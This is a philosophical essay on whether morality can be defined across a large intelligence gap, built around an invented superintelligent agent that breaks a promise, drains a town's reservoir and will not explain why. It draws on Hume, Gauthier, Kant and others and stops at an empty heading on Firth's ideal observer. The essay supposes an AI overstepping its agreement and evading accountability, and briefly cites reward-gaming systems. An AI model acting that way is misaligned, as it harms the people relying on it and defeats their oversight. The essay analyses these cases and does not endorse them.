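# Can Morality Be Defined Across a Large Gap in Intelligence?

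## What the question asks

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what morality itself is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* lists the field's concerns as the status, foundations and scope of moral values, properties and words. One of its less settled problems is whether morality can be defined across an intelligence gap, a difference so large that one party cannot follow much of the other's reasoning even when the other explains it. People worked out their moral rules under near-parity, meaning they were roughly equal in intelligence and power, so each party could understand, help and resist the other. Theologians and writers on animals have long had to think about beings outside that range, and writers on artificial intelligence now speak of "human-level" and "superhuman" morality. It is unclear whether such phrases still have a meaning across an intelligence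 gap.

An invented case illustrates the difficulty. A town of ten thousand people lives beside an agent far more intelligent than any of them. The agent might be a machine, an alien or a much-altered human. In spring the townspeople ask it to leave their reservoir alone, and it promises that it will. In October it drains the reservoir. When they ask why, it says that it had a reason but cannot explain it in terms they could follow. The townspeople truck in water all winter and argue about whether the agent has wronged them.

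### Three questions about one act

Part of the argument is about whether the definition of "wrong" covers the draining at all. If a landslide had emptied the reservoir, nobody would call the landslide wrong, however bad the result. The agent is more like a person than a landslide because it understood a request and answered it, but that leaves open how much an agent must have in common with us before moral words apply to it. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes that a machine has an ethics of its own when it can derive moral principles as well as apply them, form intentions based on them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu offers this as a working test and does not try to settle whether full moral responsibility also requires consciousness.

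Even an agent that passes the test may not have done what the town thinks it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) summarises J. David Velleman's view that different communities construct different types of action. If promising is not one of the agent's types of action, what it said in spring may have been only a forecast, which turned out to be false in October.

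Even if "wrong" does apply to the draining, the town may never be able to tell whether the act was wrong. Townspeople sometimes break promises to one another for good reasons, and they can forgive a man who missed a wedding to pull a child out of the river because he can tell them what happened. The agent has told them only that it has a reason, and it could have said the same if it simply wanted the water.

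A separate question is whether the rules about water and promises that the town's members made among themselves also bind such an outsider. Gilbert Harman, a prominent relativist, argued that telling someone what they ought to do implies that they have motivating reasons to do it. He thought people are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly entered into an agreement with others, so these judgements hold only among the parties to the agreement. Long before Harman, David Hume had made rough equality of power a condition of justice.

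Bostrom and Yudkowsky reach a milder conclusion in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an early paper on minds unlike ours. They argue that many everyday moral rules depend on empirical conditions without our noticing, and that people need to adjust the rules where those conditions fail. For example, rich societies accept that couples may decide how many children to have, and also that society must provide for children whose parents cannot or will not. These two norms conflict once a being can copy itself in minutes and each copy wants to do the same. On this account, a particular rule can fail to apply to an agent while the word "wrong" still applies to what the agent does. The town's rules about promising might not bind its neighbour, but it might still be wrong for the neighbour to leave ten thousand people without water.

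### The case turned round

Now suppose the agent judges the town. After watching for a year, it announces that something the townspeople do every day and have never thought about is seriously wrong.

The evaluator is whoever passes a moral judgement, and the subject is whoever's conduct or outlook is being judged. When the town judged the agent, it was judging upward, because theევaluator was less intelligent than the subject. Now the agent is judging the townspeople, so it is judging downward. The town had trouble accessing the agent's reasons. The agent can follow everything the townspeople thought, and could probably have predicted it, but it has no obvious way to decide which standard to use or whether to blame people for overlooking something they could not have grasped.

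Relativists call it appraiser relativism when the standards are those of whoever makes the judgement, and agent relativism when they are those of whoever is being judged. When the town judges the more intelligent agent, appraiser relativism lets it decide quickly by its own standards, while agent relativism requires it to use a standard it may be unable to understand. When the agent judges the town, appraiser relativism applies the agent's standards, so the town is condemned under rules that nobody living there could understand or deliberately obey. Agent relativism applies the town's standards, which the agent can learn well enough, much as the humans in a thought experiment by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer do what ants would want according to the ants' own concepts. But then the agent can only hold the town to what the town already accepts.

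Lu also treats the two directions separately and gives an example of how each could go wrong. People find it normal for a neighbour to profess strict moral rules and break one to avert a disaster. A machine might conclude that the neighbour is lying about his principles or does not take them seriously. People might mistake the machine's strict adherence to its own principles for a lack of moral capacity. The machine's mistake seems the less likely of the two when the gap is very large, because a far more intelligent evaluator would presumably have noticed how people use their principles. Even if it understood the neighbour, it would still have to decide whether to excuse him.

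### What "human-level" and "superhuman" morality could mean

Both phrases describe the quality of an agent's judgement or conduct. Moral standing is a separate matter, concerning how much an entity's interests count. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel raises the possibility that some entity's interests might count for more than a person's, but such an entity could still behave terribly.

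The vocabulary comes from measuring performance. In his 2016 reference entry *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky grades machines within a domain. A par-human machine does about as well as most people, a weakly superhuman one beats everybody most of the time, and a strongly superhuman one beats everybody by a significant margin. Lu applies a similar scale to morality, where human-level capacity means matching the human average and superhuman capacity means being "better than every human." Such a scale works in chess because games have winners. A moral scale needs an equivalent of winning, and that equivalent depends on what the scale is supposed to measure.

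A measure of morality might score agreement with human verdicts. Current tests of AI systems rely heavily on this approach. *Position* (2026) credits them with substantial progress on whether models reflect human moral priorities, but criticises them for neglecting whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice. Tests of reasoning also tend to use a human standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes one that scores how models identify and weigh the morally relevant features of a case, with ethicists as the baseline. If agreement is the measure, human-level morality is easy to define and superhuman morality is impossible, because full agreement earns the top mark and every departure counts as an error. The measure also depends on which humans supply the verdicts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the ancient Greeks thought slavery acceptable,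 and a machine in perfect agreement with them would have thought so too.

A superhuman judge might instead make fewer errors by a standard that both sides share. For example, a juror might condemn the draining on hearing that four households in five lost their water, but excuse it on hearing that one household in five did not. The facts are the same, so at least one of his verdicts is wrong by his own standard. *Artificial Persons* (2026) claims that frontier language models already judge novel moral cases more consistently across such changes of framing than typical human subjects do. That is an advantage, though a judge can be consistently wrong. Lu expects a superintelligence to go further and remove framing effects and similar biases by calibrating itself against large bodies of data, such as results from experiments in moral psychology. But those data record how people judge, so the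 machine already needs a standard of correct judgement to class one pattern in them as a bias and another as an insight.

Morality also involves acting on one's judgements, which people are notoriously bad at. The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", because humans do rather poorly by the standards they would want the machines to aim for. They write about both finding the moral high ground and sticking to it, but sticking to it is valuable only if the agent has found the right place. An agent that always acts on its own judgements can reliably do terrible things, and as far as the town knows, the draining may have been the work of such an agent.

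Intelligence does not guarantee the resolve to act morally, either. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis, roughly the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. As he understands the thesis, a superintelligence might know which final goal is morally adequate and still, in most situations, have no instrumental reason to change its goals to match.

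The most ambitious meaning is seeing considerations that humans miss. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it likely that future civilisations will fault ours for problems we have not even recognised. They offer two opposite guesses, that compulsory schooling may come to look like child abuse or that letting children leave school at eighteen may. Lu imagines a superintelligence that finds moral categories beyond rights, duties and utility. Suppose the agent drained the reservoir out of regard for something in such a category. Somebody would still have to judge whether it had noticed a real consideration or invented one, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that most random changes to an ethical code would strike us as folly or gibberish. That judgement requires a standard of what matters that people do not already apply in full, or they would not have missed the consideration. One candidate is what people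 would want if they were ideally reflective. According to the research organisation Forethought, many philosophical views take objective value to be just that.

### Where a standard could come from

So every one of these meanings borrows a standard, and philosophers disagree about what stands behind it.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a broader definition, that moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true, and says that only some accounts add independence from what people think or feel. Under the stricter definition, there is a fact about whether the draining was wrong, and the town and the agent might both be mistaken about it.

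Under moral relativism, the truth or justification of a moral judgement depends on the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. If the agent has others of its kind, "The agent did wrong" could be true relative to the town and false relative to the agent's kind, and no further fact would settle the disagreement.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, expressivists hold that moral claims express non-cognitive states of mind, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs. The townspeople can disapprove of any agent, so an expressivist has little trouble making sense of judging upward. Judging downward is harder to make sense of because, as Lu points out about machines, a mind could conceivably reason about morality without having emotions or desires to express.

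Error theorists think that moral claims are attempts to state facts and that all of them fail. If they are right, superhuman morality is no worse off than human morality, and the intelligence gap has nothing to do with the failure.

### Gaps of degree and gaps of kind

The kind of gap matters more than its size. The writer Vernor Vinge called a mind that thinks like a human being but much faster a "weak superintelligence". Bostrom and Yudkowsky calculate that a human mind running a million times faster would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a millennium in about eight and a half hours. If the agent by the reservoir is a mind like that, the gap is one of degree, because the agent's reason consists of ideas that people have or could learn. There may be a thousand years' worth of them, too many for any one person, but the townspeople and their descendants could check the argument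 a piece at a time.

Vinge also asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight. If it would not, dogs differ from people in kind and not just in speed, because they lack concepts that they cannot acquire. Bostrom and Yudkowsky infer that a different cognitive architecture might likewise produce insights that no human-level mind could find, or perhaps even represent, however long it had. This inference is open to doubt because people, unlike dogs, can take in explanations, write them down and build on them, which may put more within their reach than the comparison suggests.

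A gap in kind would make the positions just described harder to defend. According to Lu, relativism appeals to people because they can imagine having grown up among those they disagree with. They would then probably share the others' moral verdicts, so they conclude that they shouldn't fault them. A townsperson can perhaps imagine this for a human mind that merely runs fast, but Lu argues that no human can imagine having grown up as a superintelligence. Lu thinks realism does little better, because a superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover any moral facts that exist, and realism offers little to people who decide not to take the superintelligence's word.

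The agent's reply to the town could fit either sort of gap. If the gap is one of degree, the townspeople can reasonably ask the agent to begin explaining, and can hold a refusal against it. If the agent's reason rests on concepts no human could acquire, the request is pointless, and a refusal is not evidence of bad faith.

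## The view that morality holds only among near-equals

One old answer to the town's question is that the draining was not unjust, because rules about property and promises hold only between parties who can help and hurt one another. On this view, the townspeople can stop guessing at the agent's reason, since even a bad reason would not make the draining unjust. Most of the philosophers who developed the view were thinking about ordinary human societies. They wanted to explain why people have rules of justice at all, and their explanation implied that these rules don't cover very unequal beings.

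### Hume's powerless creatures

The best-known statement of this view is by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume argues that justice exists because it is useful, and he tests this by imagining changes to the human condition one at a time. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody owns the air. If people cared about their neighbours as much as themselves, they would not need promises to be sure of help. The rules also lapse in extreme want, when survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever keeps them afloat, whoever owns it. Justice applies between these extremes, where goods are fairly scarce and people favour themselves and their friends but can see the advantage of acting more fairly.

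Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures who live among human beings but are so weak in body and mind that they cannot resist and can never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". The "laws of humanity" would require us to treat these creatures gently, but we would not, properly speaking, owe them justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. The reason is the same as in the case of abundance. Rules against taking what we wanted from them would be useless, because taking it would never cause us any inconvenience.

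Baier (1980) points out in *Hume on Resentment* that the creatures Hume excludes can obey orders, hand over goods and resent their position. They understand well enough what the stronger party is doing to them, and Hume excludes them because they can do nothing about it.

Intelligence also affects what the rules of justice are. Later in the section, Hume supposes that an infinitely intelligent being governs the world directly and gives the largest possessions to the most virtuous. He thinks this could work well there but would destroy society if human beings tried it, because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates their own. People therefore use cruder rules, such as letting whoever makes a thing keep it. A mind that could see merit accurately might not need these rules.

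Hume wrote from the position of the stronger party. According to Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, the political philosopher Brian Barry noticed that humans would be the weaker party if they met a species with more advanced technology. Barry thought that on Hume's principles justice would then lapse at once, even among humans. The conclusion about justice among humans does not seem to follow. The townspeople can still help and hurt one another after the agent moves in next door, and water is scarcer than before, so they need rules among themselves as much as ever.

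### From Hobbes to Gauthier

A century before Hume, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nature makes people roughly equal. He wrote that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining forces with others, and he thought people were even more equal in their mental faculties. In his *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*, Hobbes defines equals as those who can do equal things to each other, and adds that anyone who can kill can do the greatest thing. The claim that people are roughly equal is factual, and it could become false. Even the strongest or cleverest person has to sleep and cannot watch everybody, but a far more intelligent agent might foresee every plot against it.

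In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard predicted in 2011 that people would stop being roughly equal in intelligence. At present, he writes, people share the same daily skills, and anyone who speaks English can learn French. He expects artificial intelligence and human enhancement to change this through a feedback loop in which wealth buys larger brains, which then earn more wealth. The most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn, which would shut most people out of social decisions. Hibbard's main fear is that superior intelligence will be combined with human corruptibility. He does not claim that the powerful would then owe the rest nothing, a conclusion that also requires Hume's premise about justice.

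John Rawls gave Hume's conditions their now-standard name, the circumstances of justice. In a passage quoted in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?* (Estlund 2016), Rawls compares justice to physical courage, which no one would need if nothing threatened life and limb. Someone who never meets danger is neither brave nor cowardly, and by the same reasoning an agent outside the circumstances of justice would be neither just nor unjust.

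David Gauthier took the view furthest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he treats morality as a constraint that rational agents accept for their own benefit, because they can all end up worse off than necessary if each pursues only his own interest. His "constrained maximiser" keeps to fair terms with anyone who will do the same, and can expect to do better than a cheat whom nobody will deal with. The resulting rules are familiar, and Ripstein (2010), in *Gauthier's Liberal Individual*, lists them as rights against force and fraud, private property and the keeping of contracts.

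In Gauthier's theory, moral rules protect only those with whom others benefit from cooperating. Wikipedia's *Morals by Agreement* summarises his condition for this as having physical and mental capacities that are roughly equal or complementary, which excludes horses. Gauthier admitted that it also excludes some human beings. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (Sugden, 2019) quotes him as placing animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

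Gauthier's exclusion is harsher than Hume's, which denies weak creatures a claim to justice but not to humane treatment. Taylor (2014) observes in *The Circumstances of Justice* that justice and morality have the same scope for Hobbes and Gauthier, so a being outside the agreement has no moral claim at all. People who are fond of it may treat it well, but anyone else makes no mistake by treating it badly.

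### Two worked models

Game theory makes the view's mechanism precise. Suppose the agent and the town share the reservoir under a rule that limits how much each may draw. The agent gets a payoff of R in each year that both keep the rule. If the agent cheats, it gets a larger payoff, T, that year. The town then stops cooperating for good, and the agent gets P in every later year. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's.

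Keeping the rule for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). The agent therefore does at least as well by keeping the rule only if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

An agent might get 5 (T) in the year it cheats, 3 (R) in each year it keeps the rule, and P in each year after cooperation breaks down. It keeps the rule if δ, the weight it gives next year relative to this year, is at least (T − R)/(T − P). When P is 1, this threshold is 2/4, so the agent must give next year at least half the weight of this year. When P is 2.9, the threshold rises to 2/2.1, or about 0.95, and when P is 3, no weight below 1 is enough. For an agent with a δ of 0.9, keeping the rule is worth a total of 30, while cheating is worth 14 when P is 1 and 31.1 when P is 2.9.

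An intelligence gap would probably raise P, because an agent that can do most things for itself loses little when its neighbours withdraw. The agent's calculation doesn't include how badly the town would suffer. Patience helps up to a point. An agent that expects to live for ten thousand years might have a δ of 0.99 and behave well when P is 2.9, but even this agent would cheat when P is 3.

The gap could also make cheating harder to detect. If the town notices only a fraction q of breaches, the threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − P)). If P returns to 1 and the town notices one breach in twenty, the agent again needs a weight of about 0.95. Cooperation is then as fragile as it was when the agent could almost do without the town, even though this agent still needs it.

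The repeated game takes the terms of cooperation as given. To see what terms unequal parties would agree on, suppose they are dividing 10 units and each party values every unit equally. The mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Here, that means each party gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. Two parties that would otherwise get nothing receive 5 units each. If the agent could take 9 units alone and leave the town with none, a deal adds only 1 unit, so the agent gets 9.5 and the town gets 0.5. If the agent could take all 10, a deal would add nothing.

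Hume's passage suggests a sharp line between those who are owed justice and those who are not. In the bargaining model, by contrast, the weaker party's share shrinks gradually and reaches zero only when that party has nothing to offer. A town with a little leverage still gets terms, though they may be too harsh for anyone to live under.

### Equality or mutual dependence

Both models depend on whether the stronger party would lose anything if the weaker one withdrew, and neither requires the parties to be equal. Hume makes a similar point when he imagines people who can each survive and reproduce entirely alone. They might be equally strong, but he thinks they would be incapable of justice because they would have no use for one another's restraint. In *Justice and Property*, an extract from his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume also remarks that humans have many more wants than means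 of meeting them, whereas a lion has the strength and agility to satisfy its appetite.

Some interpreters therefore think mutual dependence is the real condition. Zagorac reports Simon Hope's suggestion that rough equality of power brings out how much human agents depend on each other. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, reads Hume as holding that justice arises from conventions that solve important shared problems in a way people would approve of from a general point of view. Cruise rejects the standard account of Hume's circumstances of justice as less plausible than what Hume actually believed.

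Dependence explains some cases better than equality. If a frail engineer were the only person able to keep a dam standing above a valley of strong farmers, they could easily overpower her, but they would have good reason to agree terms with her and keep to them. But dependence is not enough. Plantation owners depended on enslaved people for nearly everything they sold, yet took their labour by force instead of agreeing terms. The weaker party must also be able to withhold what the stronger one needs, which is close to Hume's point about making resentment felt.

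A separate question is how often anyone has been as powerless as Hume's creatures. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, argues that the passage is about how the borders of an existing system of justice widen. Hume first supposes a powerless species, then turns to real groups. He says that Europeans in the Americas were "tempted" to imagine themselves so superior to the native peoples that they could throw off justice and even humanity. He also says that women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery, commonly manage to break the men's confederacy. Baier thinks Hume chiefly had relations between men and women in mind. Limongi adds that, for Hume, people catch the feelings of those they live among, so any creature living with us could make its resentment felt to some degree.

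This makes Hume more attractive, but it is less comfort to the town than to the groups he discussed. The Europeans were wrong about the size of the difference, and the people they oppressed could eventually prove it. In the reservoir case the difference is real, and the agent may not share its neighbours' feelings at all. The history does show that powerful people are poor judges of whether they are in Hume's situation, since they gain by believing that they are.

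### Keeping a rule and being right to keep it

The models predict when a self-interested party will keep a rule. A gang that outguns a village may have nothing to lose by robbing it, but hardly anyone would call the robbery morally acceptable. To draw a moral conclusion from the models, a defender of the view has to explain why a rule stops applying to someone who gains nothing by following it.

Estlund argues that people reach this conclusion by confusing the conditions in which a society needs rules of justice, the conditions in which such rules emerge, and the conditions in which the standard of justice applies. Hume may be right that the rules emerge only where they benefit everyone, but it does not follow that the standard applies only there. Estlund imagines people who treat one another fairly from their own motives, without rules or sanctions to make them. They do not need social rules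 of justice, but their arrangements could still be just. He accepts that justice does not apply where neither people's interests nor their opinions conflict. The agent and the town want the same water, so this condition does not rule out injustice in the draining. Even if no rule would have emerged, then, it does not follow that there was no injustice, though this does not prove that the agent was unjust.

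Gauthier can reply that a moral rule needs authority over the people it binds. As Margaret Moore notes, if he can show that moral rules further our interests, he can easily explain why we would obey them. Anyone who says the agent did wrong, even though it had nothing to gain by acting otherwise, has to find the rule's authority somewhere else. Kant tried to find it in what binds every rational being. But Gauthier's explanation looks wrong even among equals. Suppose a man beats up a sleeping stranger for fun. On Gauthier's account, the man's mistake is breaking terms that serve his own interests, and the stranger's pain matters only because the stranger would have bargained to avoid it.

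Hume's theory does not have this problem, because he explains the origin of justice and its moral force separately. In Sugden's account of the two stages, rules of property can first arise from self-interest alone, when everyone keeps them, expects others to keep them, prefers to keep them if others do, and is better off than with no rule. The moral feeling comes later, when a bystander sees one person about to treat another unjustly and shares the victim's uneasiness through sympathy, however weak the victim is. The agent and the town may have no convention for the draining to violate, but an onlooker who sees ten thousand people without water will still be uneasy. Hume would count that reaction as a matter of humanity.

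### How much protection humanity gives

Sugden thinks that Hume's duties of humanity can be as strict as those of justice. In the *Treatise*, Hume says that a father has a duty to care for his children, and Sugden thinks Hume would blame a neglectful father as severely as a man who refuses to repay a debt. Hume also says that the rich are morally obliged to share some of their surplus with people in need. Sugden points out that every British parish in Hume's day had a legal duty to support its destitute from local taxes. On this reading, humanity and justice differ in what causes the feeling of obligation, but they can be equally demanding. Hume's morality would then apply across the gap, and the agent could do serious wrong without doing an injustice.

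Zagorac is less confident. She argues that humanity, as Hume describes it, extends in principle to every being that can suffer but in practice rarely reaches beyond family and friends. Even toward them it is partly optional, since doing more is admirable but doing less usually breaks no rule. Humanity also does not change the inequality of power, and people outside the system of justice cannot expect protection for interests that conflict with those of the strong.

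Her remaining worry is paternalism, which she illustrates with a case from the philosopher Michael Ridge. Travellers in an advanced spaceship find a planet whose rational inhabitants face ecological ruin. The travellers can take them to another planet where they would live just as well. The nature of the coming disaster is entirely clear, but the inhabitants refuse to leave, so the travellers move them by force. The travellers act from humanity, yet they give the inhabitants' refusal no weight. The agent might likewise have drained the reservoir to spare the town some harm that it could not explain. A rule of justice would have given the townspeople a say over their own water, whatever the agent thought was good for them.

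Sugden's best examples are a father and a parish. In both cases, other people can blame or punish whoever neglects the duty. Nobody enforces duties to creatures outside society in this way, so Zagorac's doubts are more convincing about those duties.

A further difficulty arises when humans are the weaker party. In Hume's case the powerful are human beings, and he thinks that almost all human beings have some feeling for the happiness and misery of others. Nothing in his argument implies that a far more intelligent agent would have that feeling. If the agent lacks it, the town can still call the draining cruel, and for Hume vice consists only in such a feeling of blame, but the town's blame would give the agent no motive to stop.

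### Infants and people with severe disabilities

The most common objection to this view is that it leaves out the people who need justice most. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that Hume's criteria exclude people with physical and mental disabilities. She makes a similar complaint against the social contract tradition from Hobbes to Rawls, because it begins with an agreement between equals. A related criticism is that the tradition starts from the wrong picture of human life. Lowry's *Universalism, Vulnerability, and Egalitarianism* (2018) discusses Jerome Bickenbach's claim that disability is a universal human trait, a claim that goes together with treating people as vulnerable and interdependent from the outset. Everyone spends several years unable to follow their parents' reasons or resist their decisions, and many people end their lives in a similar position. On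 this picture, people have always made moral judgements across large differences in intelligence.

Rawls set severe and permanent disabilities aside and said that we should not expect a theory of justice to cover every case of right and wrong. Hume can say the same because he also recognizes duties of humanity, but Gauthier cannot, because his theory includes no other moral duties toward the people whom the agreement excludes.

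A contractarian (someone who derives moral rules from an agreement) can reply that the agreement is imaginary. Eggers makes this point against the assumption that animals, small children and comatose patients must fall outside morality because they cannot consent. Nobody actually consents to an imaginary agreement, so their inability to consent does not exclude them. But the imaginary bargainers still need a reason to include those who have nothing to offer. They might do it as insurance, because any of them could have an accident or develop dementia. That reason does not obviously extend to people who are severely disabled from birth, because the bargainers already know that they are not among them. It gives the agent even less reason to include the townspeople, since the agent runs no risk of becoming one.

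Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who works on game theory, gives a more ambitious reply in *Strategic Justice* (2018), where he presents a model in which aiding people who can contribute nothing is a stable convention. The repeated game above can illustrate how this might work. Suppose that helping the vulnerable reduces each contributor's payoff by c a year, and that anyone who refuses to help loses the cooperation of all the other contributors. Helping is then worthwhile as long as c is no more than δ(R − P). With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, contributors will give up as much as 1.8 a year for people who can never return the help.

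*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, an article in *Synthese*, distinguishes the charge that such a theory cannot protect the vulnerable from the charge that it does not guarantee their protection. A single model in which the vulnerable are protected is enough to answer the first charge. The second is harder to answer because, with the same numbers, a convention of ignoring the vulnerable is just as stable. Sugden also denies that Vanderschraaf's convention is mutually advantageous, and concludes that for Hume it would create duties of humanity, not justice. Eriksson (2024), writing in Swedish, reviews several replies to the objection and finds that none solves the problem.

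Vanderschraaf's approach suggests one way a morality among near-equals could protect beings far below them. If the agent had peers who refused to deal with anyone who harmed the town, it would have a selfish reason to leave the reservoir alone. The town would then rely on a convention it had no part in making and could not enforce.

Taylor would change the circumstances of justice. She rejects the accounts of Hobbes, Hume and Rawls because they exclude too many people and do not explain how the parties come to trust each other. Her list is limited resources, limited human understanding and solidarity. She defines solidarity by a joint interest, identification with the group, a disposition to empathy and mutual trust. This is a promising way to include people with disabilities, who belong to families and communities that identify with them. It helps the town much less, because the townspeople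 have no reason to think that the agent identifies with them and are unlikely to trust it after October.

The objection defeats the claim that there is no morality at all except among near-equals. Almost everyone believes that abandoning an infant is wrong, and would still believe it if the parents had nothing to lose. The objection does not defeat Hume's narrower claim, because he agrees that the parents do wrong and disagrees only about what kind of wrong it is.

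### What the view implies about the reservoir

On this view, whether the draining was unjust depends on what the agent stood to lose. If it needed nothing from the town, Gauthier would have to say that it did no wrong, despite the promise it made in spring. Hume would say that it committed no injustice but broke the laws of humanity, unless it had a humane reason for leaving ten thousand people without water. If the agent owes the town no justice, the town owes it none either, so the townspeople can lie to it or sabotage its pumps without treating it unjustly.

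If the agent needed something that the townspeople could withhold, the draining was an ordinary breach of a rule between unequal partners. The promise is some evidence that it did, because an agent with no use for its neighbours' goodwill would have had little reason to reassure them. To check, the townspeople don't have to follow the agent's reasoning about the water, but they do have to find out what it would lose if they stopped dealing with it. The agent has every reason to let them think it would lose nothing.

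## The view that one moral standard covers minds of every level

Many philosophers would count Gauthier's verdict on the draining against his theory, because they don't think the wrongness of an act can depend on how much the agent had to lose. They believe a single moral standard applies to both the agent and the townspeople, but disagree about where it comes from. Some think the standard is independent of any species, as the facts of arithmetic seem to be. Others think it is what people would endorse if they knew and understood much more than they do.

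### A standard that belongs to no species

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that moral laws must hold for all rational beings, human or not. He proposed a test in which an agent asks whether it could will that everyone act on its principle. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everybody in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man would not get his loan.

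The test does not depend on strength or usefulness, so it applies to the agent by the reservoir. Suppose the agent's principle in spring was to promise whatever would keep its neighbours quiet. If every agent acted on that principle, nobody would believe promises, and they would no longer keep anyone quiet. The agent could narrow the principle to beings as intelligent as itself, but then nobody would believe a promise from a being that intelligent.

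Kant thought ordinary people could already tell what morality required of them, without being clever, and that their difficulty was resisting temptation. He contrasted them with a "holy will", which would follow the moral law by its own nature, so the word "ought" would not apply to it. On this account, a superhuman moral agent is one that nothing can tempt, and it might be no more intelligent than a person.

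Intelligence matters far more to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he wrote that one individual's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. He held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, so a mind that can forecast consequences centuries ahead will make fewer mistakes than people do. Sidgwick also accepted that it could be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to recommend openly. An agent that drains a reservoir and refuses to explain why might therefore be acting rightly, but a thief could use the same argument to defend a theft.

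Moral realists can define superhuman morality as making fewer moral errors than people do, by the same standard, without choosing between Kant and Sidgwick. Even if human moral judgement evolved for reasons unconnected with truth, as debunking arguments claim, the definition would still hold, though people would judge badly by that standard. But the definition doesn't specify which moral judgements are correct. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand the phrase "the best move in this position" without knowing which move it is. Similarly, a townsperson can understand what it would mean for the agent to judge better than people do without learning anything about whether it should have kept its promise.

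"Fewer errors" is also imprecise. A judge who is right wherever people are right, and in some other cases too, is better by any measure. But suppose the agent is right in 99 cases out of 100, people are right in 80, and the agent's one mistake is to think torture harmless. Whether it is the better judge then depends on how much that mistake matters. A realist can say that this question also has a true answer, but people would need to know it before they could call the agent's morality superhuman.

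### Knowing what is right and doing it

There is some evidence that intelligence and morality are connected, which might suggest that an agent that knows the moral facts will act on them. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. The philosopher Peter Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other.

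Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about an agent's goals, not its skill at moral reasoning. A footballer who wants his team to win has a reason to keep that goal, because without it he might join the other side and make his team less likely to win. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has the same kind of reason to keep its goal, even if it could write excellent papers on why it should give it up.

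People seem to change their final goals after thinking about them, and Dung offers two replies. The first is that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very persuasive, because someone who comes to care about strangers for their own sake has acquired a new goal that doesn't obviously serve either drive. The second is that humans and machines may differ. Developers train most advanced AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that someone else has specified. A system can become very good at maximising almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collected points. Dung leaves it open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could also develop under almost any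 reward.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has described how knowledge could guarantee good conduct. If objective moral truths exist (moral realism), a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act to be their duty is necessarily motivated to do it (moral internalism), then a superintelligence would know its duty and be motivated to do it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Fewer probably hold both views, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

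Dung's answer depends on what internalism means. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they say he isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a strict internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make it any less dangerous. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. According to a passage quoted in the online essay *The domain of orthogonality*, an agent could be impeccable at choosing means to its ends but lack a faculty it would need to comprehend the moral facts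 fully.

Kant would object to the picture of intelligence in these arguments. For him, a rational being can both choose efficient means and act on the moral law, so a machine that only maximises paperclips is not fully rational, however clever it is. This protects his claim that reason can move every rational being, but a law for all rational beings may then not bind the maximiser, in which case it would make no sense to call its conduct wrong.

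Other realists can avoid that drawback by separating the truth of a moral claim from its power to motivate. On their view, an agent that knew the draining was wrong but felt nothing about it would still have done wrong. But they give up the hope that greater intelligence will by itself make an agent behave better.

### Firth's ideal observer

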